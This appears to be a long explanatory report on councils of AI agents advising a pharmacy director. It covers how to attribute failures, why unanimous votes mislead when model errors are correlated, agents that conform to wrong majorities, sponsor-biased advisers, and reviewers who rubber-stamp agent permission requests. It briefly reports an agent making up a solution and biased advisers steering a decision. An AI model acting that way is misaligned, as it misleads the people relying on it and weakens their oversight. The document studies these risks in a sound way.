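Corrections from the best model, Grok 4.7, led to success in 55.8% of continuations, compared with 4.5% for the original actions at the same steps, so the corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 points. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis could have looked right, because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and changed nothing.

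This kind of test takes ten continuations for each suspected step, so testing three steps takes 30. To reduce the work, Chen and colleagues replayed at most three suspected steps and watched only the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for the extra work. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that tests a suspected cause by changing the coordinating agent's messages and rerunning. It turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts at general assistant tasks into successes, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. If the rerun also fails, the suspected cause could still be the right one, because the correction itself may have been poor.

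Randomness makes replay harder still. A company that rents a model over the internet can't make it repeat its output exactly, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choices. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that rounding differs with the number of requests the vendor's computers process together. The output of the agents' tools can vary too. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 70 of 94 real runs of coding agents replayed exactly, while the others printed values that change from one execution to the next.

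A faulty replay can also look reliable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. They used a fixed rule to choose the actions, so no AI model added randomness, but the tools failed at random. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The tasks' final results were the same throughout, so checking only the results would have missed the problem. The hospital should therefore replay the failed run unchanged and compare it with the original before drawing conclusions from a changed replay.

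### Is there always one culprit?

Choosing the earliest decisive error is a convention. It makes scoring easy by giving each log a single label, but correcting step 4 or step 5 would have saved the pharmacy run just as well. One of Canale and Soulis's cases, in which a customer got an incomplete email about compensation, could also be repaired at more than one step. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five of the five continuations then succeeded. Two other models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order, and three of five continuations succeeded. Both repairs did better than their placebos. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several attributions can be valid at once, even if they name different agents, and proposes that methods return a set of plausible steps with reasons.

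Zhang and colleagues' formal definition also has a loophole, because the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Suppose the chair had misspelled the supplier's name in step 1. Correcting the spelling and every later mistake would make the run succeed, so a harmless typo would count as decisive. The annotators avoided such results by picking the most serious mistakes, but they admitted that severity can be subjective. Replay avoids the problem because the same agents continue after the correction and may still fail.

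But then a failed run may have no decisive error. Suppose member 2 misreads the limit and the chair, independently, mixes up two batch numbers. Correcting either mistake leaves the other, so the run still fails and $C(\tau)$ is empty. The four-to-one vote had the same problem, since switching any single vote did not change the result.

Wang and colleagues found a similar case. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions for a puzzle about a programming language (step 8), the coordinator passed them on unchecked (step 9), and an assistant made up a solution (step 12). Their method estimated that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped, but not enough to prevent the failure. For such cases they redefine the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most, which here was step 12. That is sensible, but it meant blaming the last of the three mistakes instead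 of the first.

Sometimes a run fails even though every agent followed its instructions. Suppose member 2's instructions are to report the average temperature for each day, and member 3's are to look for any figure above 8 °C. On a day when the drug spent two hours at 20 °C, the average could still be 7 °C, and member 3 would find nothing wrong. The run would succeed if member 2 reported peaks or if member 3 requested them. Under the earliest-error rule, member 2 is at fault, although it did exactly as instructed. The person who wrote the two incompatible sets of instructions made the real mistake, but has no step in the trace, so the formula can never attribute the failure to that person.

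### Which member should the director distrust?

The director shouldn't dismiss a member just because an attribution method identified it as the cause of one failure. If a method identifies the right agent two times in three, one dismissal in three would remove the wrong agent. Repeating the analysis might also identify a different step. When Canale and Soulis gave one model the same failed runs twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

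A short list of suspects is more useful to her than a single name, because she can often check a suspect without replay. If the list includes "member 2, limit of 25 °C", she can open the certificate and see the mistake in a minute. Replay makes more sense when the hospital is deciding whether to replace a member permanently.

It is more reliable to identify which agent causes the most failures across many logs than to identify which agent caused a single failure. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all three methods performed poorly on individual logs, but across all the Magentic-One logs, each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A hospital that keeps logs of its failed runs could check in the same way whether one agent is responsible more often than the others.

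But such counts can mislead in two ways. First, a member that does more work has more chances to fail. If member 2 ruins 6 of 200 runs and member 4 ruins 3 of the 20 it takes part in, member 2 has caused more failures, but member 4's failure rate is five times as high. Second, the method may miss the same kind of error every time, which more data won't correct. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52% for errors in the last third of a run but only 8% for errors in the first third. A method with this weakness could repeatedly attribute failures to the chair, which always acts last, when the cause was a misreading much earlier.

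The hospital can measure this weakness by planting errors. It could take 30 successful old runs, change one figure at a known step in each, let the council continue, and count how often the method finds the planted error in the runs that then fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, that uses this approach and has 12,326 labels. Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones, so the result is probably an upper limit on how often the method finds real ones.

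These methods all start from a failure that somebody has already noticed. Most of the tests also supplied the right answer, and in Chen and colleagues' study, step accuracy fell from 30% to 26% without it. The pharmacy learned the right answer only because a laboratory tested the drug. Wang and colleagues say their method should assist human analysis, not judge accountability automatically.

Finding the decisive error doesn't show what to repair, either. In the pharmacy run, the hospital could replace the model behind member 2, but the next model might misread a different certificate. It would probably do better to change member 4's instructions, even though member 4 didn't make the decisive error by the standard definition. Requiring member 4 to copy out the line of the certificate it has checked would also catch misreadings by other members.

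## How much should a person trust agreement among the agents?

Suppose on another evening all five members of the pharmacy's council advise against a recall. The director has no dissent to read and no gap in a log to ask about. The members' agreement can be much stronger evidence than one agent's advice, but only if each member could have been wrong without the others being wrong too.

### Five votes, or one vote five times

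In the favourable case, each member is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and the members' mistakes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if three, four or five members are right:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421$$

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of groups of three and four that five members can form. So the majority is right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single member.

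A unanimous answer is more reliable still. All five members are right with probability $0.8^5 = 0.32768$ and all five are wrong with probability $0.2^5 = 0.00032$. If the director thought both answers equally likely before she heard from the council, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are therefore

$$\frac{0.8^5}{0.2^5} = 4^5 = 1024 \text{ to } 1$$

Now suppose that half the time all five members repeat one shared judgement, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty summary of the ward reports. In the other half they judge independently. Each member is still right 80% of the time, so a test of single members would show no difference. But the odds become

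$$\frac{0.5(0.8) + 0.5(0.8^5)}{0.5(0.2) + 0.5(0.2^5)} = \frac{0.56384}{0.10016} \approx 5.6 \text{ to } 1$$

Almost all the unanimous mistakes now come from the shared judgement, which is wrong one time in five. Even rare sharing does a lot of damage:

| How often all five repeat one judgement | Majority is right | Odds that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 1,024 to 1 |
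| 1% of the time | 94% | 143 to 1 |
| 10% of the time | 93% | 18 to 1 |
| 50% of the time | 87% | 5.6 to 1 |
| Always | 80% | 4 to 1 |

A hospital that measures only how often the majority is right would hardly notice the difference between the first three rows. Adding members doesn't help. If nine members share a judgement half the time, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are only 4.7 to 1, lower than with five members. Nine independent members seldom all agree, so when all nine do agree, it is usually because they shared a judgement.

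The starting odds matter too. Suppose only one suspect batch in 20 needs a recall, and all five members recommend a recall. If the members judge independently, the recommendation is right 98% of the time. If they rely on one shared judgement half the time, it is right only 23% of the time.

A split vote can be stronger evidence than a unanimous one. If the members are independent, opposite votes cancel, so a vote of four to one counts as three votes, with odds of $4^3$, or 64 to 1, that the majority is right. If the members either all share one judgement or all judge separately, a dissent proves that they judged separately, so the odds stay at 64 to 1, while the possibility of a shared judgement lowers the odds for a unanimous vote to 5.6 to 1. But if the four majority members always share one judgement and only the fifth judges separately, the vote is one opinion against another, and the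 odds are 1 to 1. So the director needs to know which members share what before she can interpret the tally.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

AI models often make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. On 1,000 such questions, the models agreed unanimously 319 times and were right in 290 of those cases, or odds of 10 to 1. If their mistakes had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, though not always with the same wrong answer, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than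 one such case.

Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. Let $k$ be the number of models and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8(0.391)} \approx 2.2$$

Nine opinions therefore carried about as much information as two independent ones. At the same correlation, five models count as just under two independent votes, and adding more models can never raise the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. Human annotators scored higher, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's three sets of questions. Some of the models' shared errors may be defensible, since people disagreed about many of the sentences.

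That excuse doesn't apply to mathematics. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, from small open ones up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on problems with definite answers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). No vote can be right on such a problem, because no member has the right answer. Chen had expected about 2%, based on the correlations between pairs of models, but the comparison is rough because there were only 17 failures.

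Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't reveal how often all members fail together. A small example shows why. Two councils of three members each judge the same four batches, and the table lists the members that are wrong:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council X | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Council Y | None | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

In both councils, every member is wrong about two of the four batches, and any two members are wrong together about exactly one. If the only possible answers are "recall" and "no recall", each council is unanimous only about batch 1, where council X is wrong and council Y is right. So a hospital that wants to know how much to trust a unanimous answer has to count how often unanimous answers are wrong.

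An obvious precaution is to buy models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike between models from one developer, but also between models that are individually more accurate, so the problem may grow as models improve. And a lower correlation buys less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for two advisers that wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a correlation $\rho$ between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

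$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both rates are 20%, lowering $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share from 9.8% to 8.2%. The first term, 4%, remains even when the errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by the same amount, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the models' ordinary text answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

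Picking a panel for its diversity helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), such panels gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable ones on all ten benchmarks. They gave 4.3 fewer per 100 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but only 0.9 fewer on another well-known test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse panels also failed to reach a majority on 5.5 more questions per 100, which explains part of their advantage there.

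Running one model several times is cheaper, but its answers can agree simply because the model tends to repeat itself. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per case. The more a model's samples agreed, the more often the majority was right, but the link was weak, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Agreement predicted accuracy least well for the most consistent frontier model, which was more confident but not more accurate.

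When models are wrong, they are often wrong in the same way. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' mistakes in 100 excerpts from tutoring sessions. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the experts' agreed labels. Someone who saw only how well the models agreed with each other would have thought the labels were reliable.

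*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes four AI systems that searched companies' annual reports for financial thresholds in loan agreements. Other language models then read a sample of the reports in full. When all four systems had found a threshold, the readers confirmed it in 138 of 140 reports. When all four had found none, the readers found a threshold in 16 of 220. The systems had not overlooked any of those 16 in text they were given. In this study, unanimous failures to find anything were less reliable than unanimous findings. The pharmacy's "no recall" verdict is usually of the less reliable kind, since it means that five agents found nothing wrong in the documents they received. Adding a sixth agent won't help if the supplier's warning letter never reached the shared folder.

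The director can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. In the pharmacy, the pair could be "the batch stayed below 8 °C" and "the batch reached 8 °C or more at some point". A member that accepts both must be wrong about one, and two members that accept both share an error. In the models' text answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It can't expose two members that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and those members look the most trustworthy.

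### Members that give way to each other

Members can also start with different answers and then copy one another. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. With no information about the participants, models abandoned the answer they had given alone and adopted the wrong one 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the seven belonged to the model's own group, such as other AI systems or models of the same family, and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Even meaningless labels had an effect, with models assigned to "Group Blue" following a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

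These models answered immediately. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to reason step by step first, conformity without group labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the effect of the labels disappeared. Councils whose members reason at length may therefore be less prone to this conformity.

A correct dissenter helped the models less than it helped people. In classic experiments on conformity, people followed a wrong majority in about 32% of cases, but in only 5.5% when one other participant gave the right answer. Among the models, a correct ally from the majority's own group barely changed conformity. When the majority came from the model's group and the ally from another, conformity rose to 21.4%. So in a council of five, one correct agent may fail to persuade the other four, and its vendor's name could count against it.

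Unanimity is weaker evidence when lone dissenters sometimes give way. With the same five independent members, each right 80% of the time, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are 1,024 to 1. If a lone dissenter gives way in 13.3% of cases, whether the majority is right or wrong, some votes of four to one become unanimous and the odds drop to about 330 to 1. At 16.7%, they are about 285 to 1. This drop is large, but far smaller than the one from shared judgements. The more serious loss is that the director no longer sees the dissent when the dissenter gives way.

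Repeated debate can entrench a shared mistake if the agents are alike. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, prove in a mathematical model that as the number of identical agents grows, another round of debate becomes less likely to change the view they consider most probable. The debate's expected accuracy also falls as more of them share a misconception. The result depends on a simplified account of how models use each other's answers, but it fits the experiments in which debate added little to a plain vote. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, describe similar social pressures on a chair, an agent that combines its peers' views into a final decision.

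### Can advisers with the wrong aims still give good advice?

So far we have assumed that every member is trying to find the right answer, but advisers may want something different from what the person wants. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, these differences can cancel out, so that a user does about as well with several misaligned advisers as with one perfectly aligned adviser. The user's interests must lie within the convex hull of the advisers' interests, which means that some weighted average of the advisers' aims, without negative weights, matches her own.

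Their example is a doctor who consults several AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drug. Here are invented values for one patient, where each model adds 0.3 for its sponsor's drug:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the doctor | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value to A's model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value to B's model | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
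| Value to C's model | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average of the models | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each model ranks its own sponsor's drug first. But each drug has exactly one sponsor, so averaging the models' scores adds the same 0.1 to all three drugs and ranks them as the doctor would.

In general, let $u(a,y)$ be the value to the user of action $a$ when the true state of the world is $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ the value to adviser $i$. The condition is that there are weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and state

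$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

In the example each weight is ⅓, $c$ is −0.1 and the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.

The doctor benefits because the companies compete, and she doesn't compute this average herself. The proof concerns an equilibrium, where no company could do better by changing only its own model. Let $V$ be the doctor's expected payoff in that equilibrium and $V^*$ her expected payoff with an aligned adviser.

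1. Any company could switch to a model that tells the doctor everything useful. She would then choose the best treatment and get at least $V^*$, whichever company had switched.
2. In equilibrium no company gains from switching, so the weighted average of the companies' payoffs doesn't rise either.
3. Up to the constant $c$, this average is within $\varepsilon$ of the doctor's payoff both before and after the switch. Therefore $V^* - \varepsilon \le V + \varepsilon$, which gives $V \ge V^* - 2\varepsilon$.

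If the doctor in the example were about to prescribe drug B, the models of companies A and C would both prefer that she prescribe drug A, so at least one company would have a reason to be honest with her.

The theorem needs several assumptions besides the one about interests:

- Each company commits in advance to how its model will converse. The doctor knows these rules and makes the best possible use of them.
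- The doctor and the companies start from the same beliefs about how likely each state is, and all the models have the same information about the patient.
- The companies act separately and have reached an equilibrium.
- A single honest model could tell the doctor enough for her to find the best treatment.

Collina and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. In one version the doctor isn't perfectly rational, but she reports her current estimates truthfully and picks better treatments more often than worse ones, though not always the best. This works if her information and the models' information largely overlap, so that neither becomes much more useful when combined with the other. In another version she tests all the models and then uses only the best one. She does nearly as well as with an aligned model, even if no conversation could lead her to the ideal treatment.

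For a council, the condition about interests fails most clearly when all members share the same bias. Suppose a recall is worth 0.7 to the director and no recall is worth 0.5, but the hospital's instructions make every member add 0.3 to "no recall" to avoid shortages. Each member then values a recall at 0.7 and no recall at 0.8. Any weighted average of their values has the same bias, so the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0.15 and the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.3. No member would gain, by its own values, from convincing the director that a recall was right. All five can therefore advise against a recall, and she loses 0.2 if she follows their advice.

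If the maker of drug C offers no model, the average no longer treats the three drugs equally, and under the theorem the doctor can lose up to 0.15. The assumption of equal information fails whenever only one member has read the temperature log. The doctor in the theorem consults competing models privately, but a council often has one vendor, or members that talk to each other and a chair that talks to the director. Nobody knows whether real companies are near an equilibrium.

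Some experiments support the condition about interests. Collina and colleagues wrote 100 variants of an instruction for judging ethical scenarios, and a weighted mix of the variants' scores came closer to the original instruction's scores than any single variant's did. A weighted mix also came closer than any single variant to people's actual film ratings and opinion poll answers. But reworded instructions err in different directions, while models in a real council may err in the same direction. The theorem also gives no weight to a majority, since one adviser with a reason to tell the truth is enough if the person listens to it.

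### How people react to agreement

Several agents can persuade a person more than one agent can, even when they add no new arguments. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents, which presented the same content in every condition. People shifted more towards the agents' position with several agents than with one, and felt more pressure to agree. Five agents had no stronger effect than three, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position. Younger participants were easier to influence.

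Those questions had no correct answer, so the shift wasn't necessarily a mistake. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran an experiment with 348 people, using questions that did have correct answers. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. For each of 50 cases, they gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer.

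The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that predict through a series of yes-or-no tests. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were right in exactly 70% of the cases and had GPT-4o explain their predictions in words. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the medians were 64% and 68%. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers weren't significantly better than one on any task.

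A larger panel didn't make people follow the advice much more often, but a unanimous one did. When all three advisers contradicted a participant's first answer on the income task, the participant switched 84% of the time. Participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong. Participants also became more confident after unanimous advice. One said that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", while others deliberately treated the votes as a statistic. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone didn't change how accurate people were or how often they followed the advice.

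The order in which agents come to agree can also matter. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put each of 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents for four rounds. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed and two supported the participant. The gradual condition began like the minority condition, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

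Opinions on factual statements changed fastest and most under the majority. The difference from the gradual condition was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which is medium to large. Confidence rose early under the majority, and in the middle of the session it was 0.67 to 0.80 higher than in the minority condition. It rose later in the gradual condition, but by the end it was 0.77 higher than in the minority condition. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like growing evidence even when there is no new information. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of value.

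*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reports a related effect in a study of 480 people. An AI tried to persuade each participant to eat more healthily, and in some conditions a second AI listened alongside. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second AI said it was convinced, and less when it stayed unconvinced. A director who watches a council's dissenter give in during a debate may be persuaded in the same way, even if the dissenter only conformed.

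Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of people and AI agents agree on a description of an abstract shape over 40 rounds. The agents' descriptions were more alike than the people's before anyone communicated. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, then increasingly adopted it as the agents' versions converged. In groups that were one-third agents, the agents supplied 61% of the final vocabulary.

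### What one dissent changes

A single dissent makes people more willing to keep their own answer. The table shows the results from Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of three, for cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Advisers | Switched to the majority's answer | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | Adopted the answer of a correct majority | Right in the end |
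|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All agree | 84% | 21% | 90% | 57% |
| Income | One dissents | 44% | 60% | 46% | 51% |
| Reoffending | All agree | 56% | 42% | 54% | 53% |
| Reoffending | One dissents | 28% | 75% | 31% | 47% |
| Dating | All agree | 63% | 32% | 59% | 57% |
| Dating | One dissents | 35% | 65% | 37% | 48% |

When the panel included a dissenter, people kept far more of their correct answers, but also more of their wrong ones. Final accuracy in these cases was, if anything, slightly lower. The dissent reduced conformity without making people noticeably better at telling good advice from bad.

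Part of the difference may come from the cases. Tsuchiya and Baba recorded when the decision trees happened to agree, rather than assigning people to see agreement or dissent. Agreement is more likely in easy cases, where people may also follow advice more readily. To isolate the effect of a dissent, researchers would have to show the same case to some people with it and to others without it. Decision trees may also disagree in different ways from language models, which can produce long arguments for their mistakes.

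Lee and Lee did assign their conditions, but in their minority condition the lone dissenter opposed the participant while two agents took the participant's side. People may have changed their opinions less simply because most of the group agreed with them. Lee and Lee also measured changes in opinion and confidence, not whether people ended up closer to the truth. Their participants' comments are more informative on this point. Some dismissed the supportive agents as yes-men and took the dissenter more seriously, and they moved towards its view when its reasons were easier to verify. Others became suspicious when agents changed sides without explanation.

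One dissenter among five advisers has less effect than one among three. On the reoffending task, people who disagreed with the majority switched 67% of the time when all five advisers agreed and 38% when one dissented. On the dating task, the figures were 65% and 42%. On the income task, the drop from 88% to 74% wasn't statistically significant. A single dissent didn't significantly improve people's ability to keep a correct answer on any of the three tasks. On the reoffending task, it left people who disagreed with the majority less accurate, with 37% of their final answers correct, compared with 67% when the advisers were unanimous. Across all four-to-one votes, however, including those where the participant had agreed with the majority from the start, people's final answers were more accurate than their first ones.

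A dissent can therefore give the pharmacy director a reason to stop and look, but it doesn't show her which side is right. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority had it only 84.3% of the time. A minority often held the right answer, but other minority views were wrong. The director could settle the temperature gap question because the fifth member had named a specific fact she could check with the storeroom.

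When the panel of five split three to two, people's final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first answers on any task. People who disagreed with the majority moved to its side only 21% to 30% of the time, and on two of the tasks they ended up less confident than they had started. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. Some participants did say that disagreement confused them, but a close vote also provides little information. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a three-to-two majority is no more reliable than a single adviser, because two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one.

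Wide disagreement is most likely to confuse a director who has many opinions to read, little time, and no way to see what the disagreement is about. If three council members rely on the supplier's certificate and two on the temperature log, she can compare the two documents. But if all five give long general assessments of risk, she learns little from the split except that the case is hard.

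## Which procedures make the human's decision better?

People decide more accurately when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer and a second person settles any disagreement, according to a reanalysis of ten datasets. There is less evidence for other procedures, and nearly all the experiments used a single AI adviser instead of a council. A hospital still needs some procedure, because people who approve an AI's actions one after another soon stop checking them.

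### Why approval decays

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one request was to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

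The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check that it wanted to turn on by default. Neither fact explains why testers did worse later in a session. A possible explanation is that those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

Many users turn off the requests. About 62% have at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often.

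The same people object readily when they can see something they dislike. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions from volunteers who publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts.

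But users can complain often and still miss hidden flaws. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the writing with it. Yet the agent's code introduced 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as the shared code, and 3.8 times as many as code that people wrote alone.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed an automatic check, and sometimes it had a silent defect that passed the check. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. So asking the pharmacy director whether she is sure wouldn't help much. How long she spent on the case is more informative, since programmers took 10.8 minutes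 on average when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

A visible failure made the programmers alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of the 11 that were separated from the failed check by one correct result. Those 11 cases involved six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Besides tiredness, limited attention and anchoring can affect the director's decisions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) that attributes automation bias to limited attention. People are most likely to skip their own check when they have many other things to think about, as the director does with fourteen approvals on her list at ten to six. Anchoring can affect even the first approval of the day. If she sees "no recall" before she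 has formed a view, that verdict becomes her starting point, and she is more likely to agree with it.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to notice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice the more a system does by itself, although they have to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) applies this to AI agents and adds a feedback loop. If developers train a system on people's approvals, approvals from tired reviewers reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries make the next reviewer less careful.

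Their evidence that people lose skill by overseeing agents is early, and much of it comes from self-reports or studies of other tasks. The evidence that skill matters is better. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A pharmacist who gets used to the council but forgets how to read a stability certificate would probably become worse at checking its work.

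### Answering before the council does

The director's simplest defence against anchoring is to write down "recall" or "no recall", with a reason, before the screen shows the council's verdict. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, because they force people to think when they would otherwise just react. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Comparing the director's written record with her final decision also shows whether the council changed her mind.

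According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single, separate decisions. In five earlier studies, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. But three kinds of forcing function failed in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The versions that most reduced overreliance also often frustrated people.

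Having people answer before they see a council's advice may not be enough to stop them from giving up correct answers. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, everyone answered first, and on one task people still gave up most of their correct answers when all three advisers disagreed with them.

A hospital could also withhold the recommendation until the director has read the certificates, the temperature log and the ward reports. An experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gives some reason to try this order. People who read a model's answer and then researched the question online became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they looked for evidence that supported it.

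That experiment didn't test the reverse order, though, and reading first doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study of several forcing functions, including one that made people read first, as evidence that forcing can worsen automation bias. The council can also steer her without stating a verdict if it chooses which documents she reads.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

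Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, take the idea of answering first a step further. In their hybrid confirmation tree, the person never gets the chance to give way to the AI:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, decides between them.

In the pharmacy, the director might write "recall" while the council concludes "no recall". A second pharmacist would then read the documents and decide. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second pharmacist has to work only when the director and the council disagree.

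Let $p_H$ be the probability that a person is right and $p_A$ the probability that the AI is right. If their mistakes are independent, the tree is right with probability

$$\pi_{\text{tree}} = p_H p_A + p_H(1-p_A)p_H + (1-p_H)p_A p_H$$

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right. With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, this gives

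$$0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826$$

So the tree is right 82.6% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI alone.

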